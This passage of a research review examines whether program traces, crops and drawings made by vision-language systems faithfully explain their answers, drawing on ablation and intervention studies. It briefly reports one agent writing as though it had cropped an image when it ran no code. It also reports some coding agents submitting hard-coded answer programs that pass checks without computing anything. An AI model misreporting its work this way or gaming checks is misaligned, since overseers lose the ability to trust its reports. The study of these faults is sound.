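Panagopoulou and colleagues raised their system's accuracy on GQA by using programs less often. If a program scored below 0.7 on its tests, the system discarded it and put the whole question to BLIP-2. Accuracy with CodeLlama-7B was then 54.2%, about five points higher than with choosing the best of five programs. VisProg's programs added little on the same benchmark. With a single program per question, it scored 48.2%, while the VQA model it used as a module scored 47.8% by itself.

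Khandelwal and colleagues tried to find out how much of ViperGPT's success comes from its programs and how much from BLIP-2. ViperGPT's developers had chosen a different set of modules for each benchmark. With those modules, it beat BLIP-2 by 6.2 points on GQA and 11.1 points on OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, for an average lead of 8.7 points. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the full set of modules every time, it beat BLIP-2 by 2.1 points on GQA but trailed by 3.6 on OK-VQA, for an average deficit of 0.8. The original prompts for each benchmark were not public, so some of the drop could come from the prompts rather than the modules.

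They then removed modules. These are the percentages of answers that a language model judged correct on four benchmarks:

| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, asked directly | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 (better of two prompts) | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 |

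The version in the last row still writes programs, but they can call only BLIP-2. On average, it kept 95% of the full system's performance with the better of two prompts for each benchmark, and 91% or 92% with either prompt alone. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 accounts for most of the full system's performance.

ViperGPT's results without BLIP-2 complicate this conclusion, because it kept 84% of its performance by using other modules. But that figure depends on lenient scoring. Under OK-VQA's own rules, which compare the answer's wording with people's answers, the score fell from 37.2 to 7.7.

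Reading a program explains almost nothing about how an answer was produced if the program only passes the question to BLIP-2. Two programs for the question "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?" illustrate this.

```
Program A:
  mirror = image.find('mirror')[0]
  region = image.crop_right_of(mirror)
  return region.simple_query('What color is the curtain?')

Program B:
  return image.simple_query(
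      'What color is the curtain to the right of the mirror?')
```

Both programs might return "red". Program B is easy to read, and its trace is faithful, since the system did send BLIP-2 that question and return the reply. But the trace contains only the question and the answer, which the user already had. If BLIP-2 based its answer on the curtain on the left, the trace would not show it. A person can check more of Program A's work, because its trace shows which object the system took for the mirror and which part of the image it searched. BLIP-2 still names the color for unknown reasons, and if the region contains two curtains, it also chooses between them.

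A program therefore explains an answer only to the extent that it divides the question into parts, and the same system can do this for one question but not the next. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't measure how often ViperGPT writes programs like B. A program that calls only BLIP-2 can still divide a question by sending BLIP-2 several simpler ones and combining the answers in Python.

Their results undermine the argument that a system with visible steps is more accurate because of those steps, but they don't show that programs are useless as explanations. If Program A is as accurate as BLIP-2, its visible steps are a reason to prefer it.

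Steps written in ordinary English can also help with accuracy. In another experiment, a language model generated follow-up questions in English, one at a time, for BLIP-2 to answer, then produced an answer to the original question. This method kept 92% of the performance of the equivalent ViperGPT on three benchmarks with open answers, and scored 4 and 17 points higher than it on two multiple-choice benchmarks. A reader might find such an exchange easier to follow than Python, but the language model can produce its final answer without using the replies it has collected.

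### Agents that crop images

The image-cropping agents that Hou and colleagues audited can also ignore their intermediate results, because one VLM both crops the image and writes the answer. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in large photographs, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that contained the target, as judged by GPT-4o.

Hou and colleagues blame the way these agents learn. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for right answers, and sometimes for using a tool at all, but not for using it sensibly. An agent that could already answer a question lost nothing by cropping the wrong place. The researchers trained their own agent, CodeV, with a reward that also covers the crops:

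```
reward = a * (score for the answer)
       + b * (average score for the tool steps)
```

The weight `b` is smaller than `a`, so the answer still matters most. A second VLM scores each tool step on whether the crop clearly shows something useful. It receives the question and the crop but not the agent's code or written reasoning. A crop that takes in most of the photograph gets a low score, which stops the agent from earning an easy reward by barely cropping. On tasks that don't need a visual search, a tool step earns almost nothing, although obvious misuse still brings a penalty.

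The table gives percentages of all questions. HRBench-8K uses much larger images than V*.

| Agent | V*: right answer | V*: right answer and target in a crop | HRBench-8K: right answer | HRBench-8K: right answer and target in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

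On V*, CodeV was exactly as accurate as DeepEyes but found the target much more often. About 80% of CodeV's correct answers came with a good crop. Thyme's figures are low largely because it rarely used its tools. It sometimes wrote as though it had cropped the image when it had not run any code.

The improvement didn't carry over fully to harder images. On HRBench-8K, fewer than one in five of CodeV's right answers came with a crop of the target, though this was still about twice DeepEyes' rate.

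The audit also measures nearly the same thing that CodeV's training rewarded, though with a different model as the judge. It shows that CodeV learned to crop the right object, but not whether CodeV bases its answer on the crop, because the agent also has the whole photograph. A model can evidently answer most V* questions without a crop. The model that CodeV started from scored 75.0% on V* without any tools. A version trained with a reward for accuracy alone drifted toward reasoning in text without tools, yet it scored 82.7%, about two points below CodeV.

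### Finding the faulty step

A trace can help show why a system gave a wrong answer. Gupta and Kembhavi read about 100 of VisProg's rationales for each task and sorted the failures by cause. On GQA, the leading cause was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the samples. More example programs would help with this. On NLVR2, the dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, the leading cause was errors by the VQA module, and they estimate that a better module could raise performance by up to 24%. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that the two tasks needed different fixes.

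*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested ViperGPT on three tasks with explicit rules: adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same color. GPT-4o wrote one program per task, and ViperGPT applied it to every test image.

| Task, smallest version | ViperGPT's accuracy | Program by GPT-4o | Object detector on three sample images |
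|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two three-digit numbers | 19.7% | Correct | Failed to find each digit |
| Odd number of ones among three digits | 85.7% | Correct | Found every digit |
| Same shape, same color, with three objects | 96.6% | Correct | Found every object |

The program for addition was right, but the system scored below the 27.0% that its VLM achieved alone. The program's first step is to find the digits, and the trace shows that the detector's boxes didn't match them, so the rest of the code added the wrong numbers.

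When CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs instead, its code for the addition and shape tasks was logically wrong, and accuracy on addition fell to almost zero. A person who saw only the answers would know that ViperGPT was bad at addition in both cases. If they also read the programs and looked at the detector's boxes, they could tell that both systems needed a better detector and that the one using CodeLlama also needed better code.

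The diagnosis is based on three images per task, and the researchers didn't replace the detector's boxes with correct ones to check whether accuracy would recover. It also leaves some failures unexplained. On the task about odd numbers of ones, accuracy fell from 85.7% with three-digit rows to 45.4%, worse than guessing, with five-digit rows, but the published boxes for that task come only from three-digit images. Still, the diagnosis is the kind of help we would expect from programs under the weaker claim, and a heat map over the digits would not have distinguished a bad detector from bad arithmetic.

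The tasks were also easy to audit because the rules were explicit, the programs were short, and anyone can see whether a box surrounds a digit. Most importantly, the researchers looked for faults because the answers were wrong, whereas the faulty programs that Panagopoulou and colleagues found had all given correct answers.

### One program for many questions

VisProg and ViperGPT normally write a new program for every question, so checking one program tells a person little about the next, and checking thousands is impractical. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps at most one program for each family of tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or finding the route through a maze with the fewest turns.

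A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a program and runs it on training examples with known answers. It receives a report of which examples the program got right, where the program crashed, and what its intermediate measurements and images looked like. It then revises the program and runs it again. The system also learns a rule for when to trust the program, based on measurements the program outputs about its own processing. For example, a program that looks for a repeating pattern can output how strong the repetition is. After this stage, neither the program nor the rule changes.

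The program runs on each new question, and the system returns its output if it passes the checks. Otherwise, an ordinary agent answers the question without seeing the program's results. Across four benchmarks with 69 task families, average accuracy rose from 66.8% for the agent alone to 76.1% for the combined system.

The researchers also tested giving the program's result to the agent and letting it write the final answer. On one benchmark, where this affected 268 questions, the agent turned ten correct results into wrong answers and corrected four wrong ones. On another, where it affected 71 questions, the agent made seven correct results wrong and corrected one. The agent usually kept the program's result, but when it didn't, a trace ending with the program would have explained an answer the system didn't give. Returning the program's result directly avoids this mismatch and was slightly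 more accurate in these tests.

Some evidence suggests that the reports helped the language model find faults. In a controlled comparison, programs that it revised with feedback led to 75.9% accuracy on the first benchmark, compared with 73.5% when it wrote each attempt independently. On the second, the scores were 46.6% and 46.0%. The feedback also included the earlier programs and their scores, so the intermediate results may explain only part of the improvement. A language model read these traces, and people might find them less useful.

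A fixed program is much better suited to an audit because one careful reading, which is hard to justify for a single question about one van, can serve hundreds of questions. A person could confirm once that the maze program turns the picture into a grid and searches the grid for the route with the fewest turns. For each answer, they would then only have to check that the grid matches the picture.

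But Liu and colleagues chose their programs by accuracy on labeled examples, not by whether the logic was sound. A program that has to work on many examples is less likely to be right by luck than one written for a single photograph. It can still rely on a regularity that all the training examples share, such as a correct option that always has slightly sharper edges, and the rule for when to trust the program comes from the same examples. A person would have to read the program to find out whether it does this. The tasks also suit code unusually well, since mazes, jigsaws and printed patterns consist largely of features a program can measure. Questions about ordinary photographs depend more on recognizing objects, and even a fixed program would have to rely on a neural network for much of that work.

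## Experiments that change an intermediate step

CodeV's traces look the same whether it uses a crop or answers from the whole photograph. Researchers can tell these cases apart by replacing the crop and leaving everything else unchanged. The answer should change only if the model was using what the crop showed.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes from an image and a question to an answer. The first bypasses the intermediate step, which is a crop of the image. The second goes through what the crop contains, and it is the only route that makes the crop part of the explanation. The third goes through the act of cropping, since a model may become more confident just because it requested a crop.

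### Two kinds of change

An intervention needs one change that should alter the answer and one that should not. Take the earlier scene of five objects and the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" The correct answer is 1. If someone edits the object table to make the small blue cube red, the answer should become 2. If they make the red cylinder blue instead, it should stay at 1, because the cylinder is not a cube. Three imaginary systems might respond like this:

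| System | Blue cube becomes red | Red cylinder becomes blue |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the table as intended | 2 | 1 |
| Ignores the table | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks down after any edit | 0 | 0 |

The second system passes a test that includes only the harmless edit. The third system would seem to depend on the table if researchers made only the first edit and counted how often the answer changed. Checking for the specific new answer helps, but researchers still need the harmless edit to find out whether a system reacts to details that shouldn't matter.

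### Vis2State: editing the description of a puzzle

In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) made both kinds of change in a system that solves visual puzzles. A VLM first inspects the picture with tools that crop it, read colors or measure regions. It then writes a description of the puzzle, called the state, and a Python function, `solve(state)`, that works out the solution from the state without receiving the image. The state plays a similar role to NS-VQA's object table, but the VLM decides what it contains for each puzzle.

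For one puzzle about pushing a box to a goal, the state was roughly:

```
grid:   6 by 6
box:    (2, 3)
goal:   (3, 4)
player: (4, 4)
walls:  the border, and (1, 3)
```

Each pair gives a row and a column, counted from zero. The goal is one row below the box and one column to the right, but two pushes aren't enough to get it there. To push the box down first, the player would have to stand at (1, 3), which is a wall. If the player pushes it right first, they can't get above it to push it down. The shortest solution is four pushes (left, down, right, right), and the program returned four. Without the tools, the same VLM missed the wall, misplaced the goal, and answered two.

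Good interventions are easy to identify in this state. Deleting the wall at (1, 3) should change the program's answer from four to two, and moving the player's starting position to (4, 1) should leave it at four.

Jin and colleagues ran similar tests on other puzzles, using 200 questions from AlgoPuzzleVQA, on puzzles such as water jugs and the Tower of Hanoi, and 200 from PuzzleVQA, on patterns of numbers, colors and sizes. They kept each saved program and its answer options fixed and replaced only the state. Separate reference programs computed the correct answer for each edited state.

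| State given to the saved program | AlgoPuzzleVQA: correct | PuzzleVQA: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
| Edited so that the answer should change | 196 (98.0%) | 187 (93.5%) |
| Edited so that the answer should stay the same | 200 (100%) | 197 (98.5%) |

In nine of the 17 failures on answer-changing edits, the program calculated the right new value but returned the wrong option letter or none. The programs therefore calculated the new value correctly in at least 392 of 400 cases.

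This is strong evidence that these programs use the state. The model had seen the image before it wrote the programs, so it could have solved a puzzle itself and written a function that always returned "B". That function would have passed every test in the last row and failed every test in the middle one.

The result also suggests that people could correct errors by editing the state. If someone notices that the state lacks a wall and adds it, the program will probably give the right answer. But the researchers updated every copy of each fact they changed, and a user who corrected only one copy could leave the state inconsistent.

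The scores in the first row are perfect because the researchers included a puzzle only if its saved program had solved the original version and a reference program could check the edits. They did not require the program to solve the edited versions, so the selection didn't guarantee the other results. The test excludes programs that failed on their original puzzles, and those programs may also use their states less reliably.

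The test also covers only the saved programs. In normal use, the VLM reads the program's result and then submits an answer while it still has access to the image. It can also answer without running a program, as in one color puzzle where it worked out the number of swaps directly from color measurements. The 98.0% and 93.5% therefore don't measure how often the system's final answer follows from the state.

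The test also does not show that the state matches the image, because a program would search the state in the same way even if a wall were in the wrong place. When Jin and colleagues examined 1,709 questions that the VLM had answered incorrectly without tools, Vis2State corrected 75.9% of the errors in search and computation but only 55.4% of those in perception. The interventions also used the two datasets on which the system was most accurate. The system answered only 49.1% of questions correctly on VisuLogic, a harder set of visual logic questions.

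**What the state adds to accuracy.** To separate the benefit of the state from the benefit of the tools, the researchers tested the same VLM in five configurations. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Configuration | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 82.3 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 85.2 |
| Image inspection | 92.1 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
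| Code | 90.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Inspection and code | 96.9 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| Inspection and code, with an explicit state | 97.8 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 93.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from inspecting the image more closely. The explicit state adds six points on VisuLogic but less than two on each of the other benchmarks. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, it adds about 15 correct answers out of 1,800.

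The version with a state also generated 1.7 to 2.8 times as many output tokens (pieces of text) as the version with only inspection and code. That estimate comes from 100 questions per dataset that every configuration had answered correctly, so the ratio may differ on harder questions. The prompt for the version with a state also gave extra guidance on checking facts. Some of the accuracy gain could come from that guidance or the additional reasoning, rather than from keeping the state separate from the program. Even with no gain in accuracy, the separation may be worth the extra tokens to someone who wants to inspect or correct the system.

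### Programs that only redraw an answer

Some real programs behave like the function that always returns "B". In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) a picture of a puzzle and asked them to write a program that draws a video of the solution. The researchers then took 1,385 programs that had solved the puzzle they were written for and ran each one on a different puzzle of the same kind.

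In one puzzle, three circles grow from left to right, and the solver has to pick the next one from four candidates. Claude Code's program measures the widths as 21, 39 and 57 pixels, calculates that they increase by 18, and looks for a circle 75 pixels wide. Codex worked out the answer before writing its program, which contains only fixed coordinates for highlighting the correct candidate. Both programs got the same score. On a new puzzle, Claude Code's program would measure again, while Codex's would highlight the same position as before.

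Luo and colleagues call the first kind of program depictive and the second propositional. Depictive programs made up 67% of the programs for perception tasks, such as finding or measuring objects, but only 33% for tasks about abstract rules and 27% for tasks that required outside knowledge. Propositional programs made up 26% for abstract rules and 28% for outside knowledge. The remaining programs transferred only part of their answer or drew a different wrong answer. The depictive group includes programs that crashed while measuring the new picture, so not all of them worked on a second puzzle.

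The difference matters for interpretability because a propositional program records only the conclusion, even when it is short, clear and correct. The agent did the reasoning earlier, and a reader can't check it from the code. In this case, someone who knows Python could probably notice the fixed coordinates without running anything. Rerunning the program is a more dependable test, especially when the code is long or its comments describe a calculation it doesn't perform.

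Even a depictive program may not show how the agent first found the answer. For a puzzle about marking the second-largest circle, Codex stated which circle to mark and wrote a program that measured all the circles. The program worked on a new picture with four circles, although a comment in the code still referred to three. The code fully explains how the program chose the circle in the video, but Codex may have picked that circle by eye before the program ran.

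### See2Think: corrupting a drawing

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that draw on an image while they reason. At each step, the model can write a structured command, such as to highlight a region or draw a line between two points. A separate image editor carries it out and returns the new picture. The model can then continue, with the original image still available.

The test has 1,200 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, chemistry, computer-drawn 3D scenes and robot tasks. To remove problems that don't require the image, the researchers had one model describe each image and another try to answer from the description alone. They dropped a problem if the second model answered correctly in at least three of five attempts.

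They ran four models in four settings. In the last one, the image editor deliberately changed something important to the question, and the model was not told. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Text reasoning only | Commands without drawings | Drawings shown | Corrupted drawings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
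| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

For every model except o3, accuracy was lower with the drawings than with the commands alone. On geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text reasoning and 46% with the drawings, which was worse than the 55% it scored with corrupted drawings. The likely cause is the image editor, which often made mistakes even in the uncorrupted drawings. An automatic judge scored the commands about 0.97 out of 1 for relevance, but the drawings only about 0.61 for carrying them out accurately.

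Corrupting the drawings reduced accuracy most on the 3D scenes, which come from CLEVR and a related dataset. The average drop was 13.6 points, with drops of 19.5 for o3, 17 for Qwen3-VL, 13 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5.5. In one example, false markings changed a count from two to five. On the 2D problems and real-world scenes, accuracy fell by less than half a point on average.

An unchanged average doesn't prove that the models ignored the drawings, because some answers can become right while others become wrong. Depending on the model, 33% to 54% of answers changed when the drawings were corrupted. But some answers would probably change between any two runs, so these figures overstate the effect of the corruption by an unknown amount.

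The study also shows that reading a trace can be an unreliable way to judge whether a model's accuracy depends on its drawing being right. The automatic judge scored how clearly the later reasoning in each trace used the drawing. In 3D scenes, corrupting the drawing lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when the judge had given full marks and by 3.5 points when it had given zero. But among traces with full marks, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on 2D problems and rose slightly in real-world scenes.

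Yan and colleagues wrote instructions for a harmless edit, which would change only the background or other unimportant details, but did not use it in the reported experiments. Some of the loss in 3D scenes could therefore come from the picture being oddly altered rather than from the false evidence in it. The contrast between 3D scenes and the other problems makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but a harmless edit would have tested it directly.

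Many of the corruptions were also flawed. People checked 120 of them on five criteria, such as whether the change was relevant and looked natural, and only 56.7% passed all five. On those, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, a difference of only six answers.

### When a model can ignore its own crops

Vis2State's programs receive only the state, so any information about the puzzle has to come from there or from what the model wrote into the code. The models in See2Think have another source of information, and so do agents that crop photographs. Wang and colleagues replaced every crop that an agent requested with a random part of the same photograph, then let the agent continue. The results on the V* benchmark vary enormously:

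| Agent | Accuracy with its own crops | Accuracy with random crops | Runs with random crops that used up all tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

Thyme writes code to crop images. Replacing its crops with random ones changed its accuracy by between -1.0 and +1.1 points across all five of the study's benchmarks. The code accurately records which part of the image Thyme selected, but the answer hardly depends on what the crop shows.

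The collapse in the last two agents' accuracy is harder to interpret because part of it came from never giving an answer. The agents often detected that a crop wasn't the one they had requested and repeated the request until they ran out of calls. When the researchers made them answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. These agents do seem to use their crops, but the size of the original drop exaggerates how much. Editing Vis2State's state while the whole system is running could create a similar problem, since the VLM might detect and correct the edit.

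To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues also changed one crop at a time. They stopped the agent right after a crop and read off the probability it gave to each answer option. They then did the same with a random crop in place of the real one:

```
lead = P(correct option) - P(most likely wrong option)
visual evidence gain = lead after real crop - lead after random crop
```

For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so nearly all the apparent benefit came from the third route, the act of cropping. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by an average of 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one. Its real crops helped mainly when the lead was not already high. In the 64% of cases where the lead was above 0.95 before the crop, the gain was about zero, and in the rest it averaged 0.55. This difference supports Jacovi and Goldberg's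 proposal to grade faithfulness by type of input.

Written reasoning can affect accuracy more than crops do. When Liu and colleagues inserted mistakes into the text that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had written, accuracy changed much more than when they replaced the crops. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that generates images as it reasons. Removing or corrupting its intermediate images disrupted later steps more than removing or contradicting its intermediate text. Each image this model generates becomes an input to the next step, so it is more central than an optional crop.

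### Hiding the image to make a step matter

Designers can make an answer depend on an intermediate step by removing other sources of information. Vis2State does this by withholding the image from its programs. CodeV's training rewards relevant crops but leaves the full photograph available as another source.

Because of this restriction, the program can't discover a wall that the state leaves out. A model that still has the image can overrule a bad crop or drawing. Doing so may be sensible, but it makes the trace harder to interpret because a reader can't tell when it has happened. Vis2State compromises by letting its VLM, but not its program, look at the image again and revise the state. Passing the program's result straight to the user, as in *VisualCoding*, would make the trace more faithful but remove the VLM's last chance to catch an error.

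A model can also learn to depend on an intermediate step if designers restrict its view only during training. *How and What to Imagine?* (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that receives two photographs of a room from different positions and answers questions such as which side of the sofa the lamp is on. The model first generates a third image, such as a panorama joining the two views. With ordinary training, it learned to draw the panorama but made little use of it.

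The researchers therefore hid half of one photograph from the part of the computation that produces the answer. The part that draws the panorama could still use both full photographs, so the model had to get the hidden information through the panorama. They introduced the restriction gradually because learning collapsed when they applied it from the start.

The researchers then tested the finished models with both photographs fully visible. They let each model draw its panorama but blocked its access to the panorama before it answered. This barely affected the model with ordinary training. The model with restricted training lost accuracy on three of four benchmarks, which shows that it had come to rely on the panorama for those three. Its accuracy on unfamiliar, real-world benchmarks also averaged 40.0%, compared with 37.6% for the model with ordinary training.

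Blocking the panorama revealed this change, which is barely visible in the average attention weights. The panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images after ordinary training and 65.2% after restricted training.

But a model can rely on an inaccurate image. When Yang and colleagues gave a separate VLM correct panoramas of computer-generated rooms, its accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Panoramas drawn by the model with restricted training didn't improve the VLM's overall accuracy. They helped with counting, distance and direction, but made the VLM worse at identifying which object appeared in both photographs.
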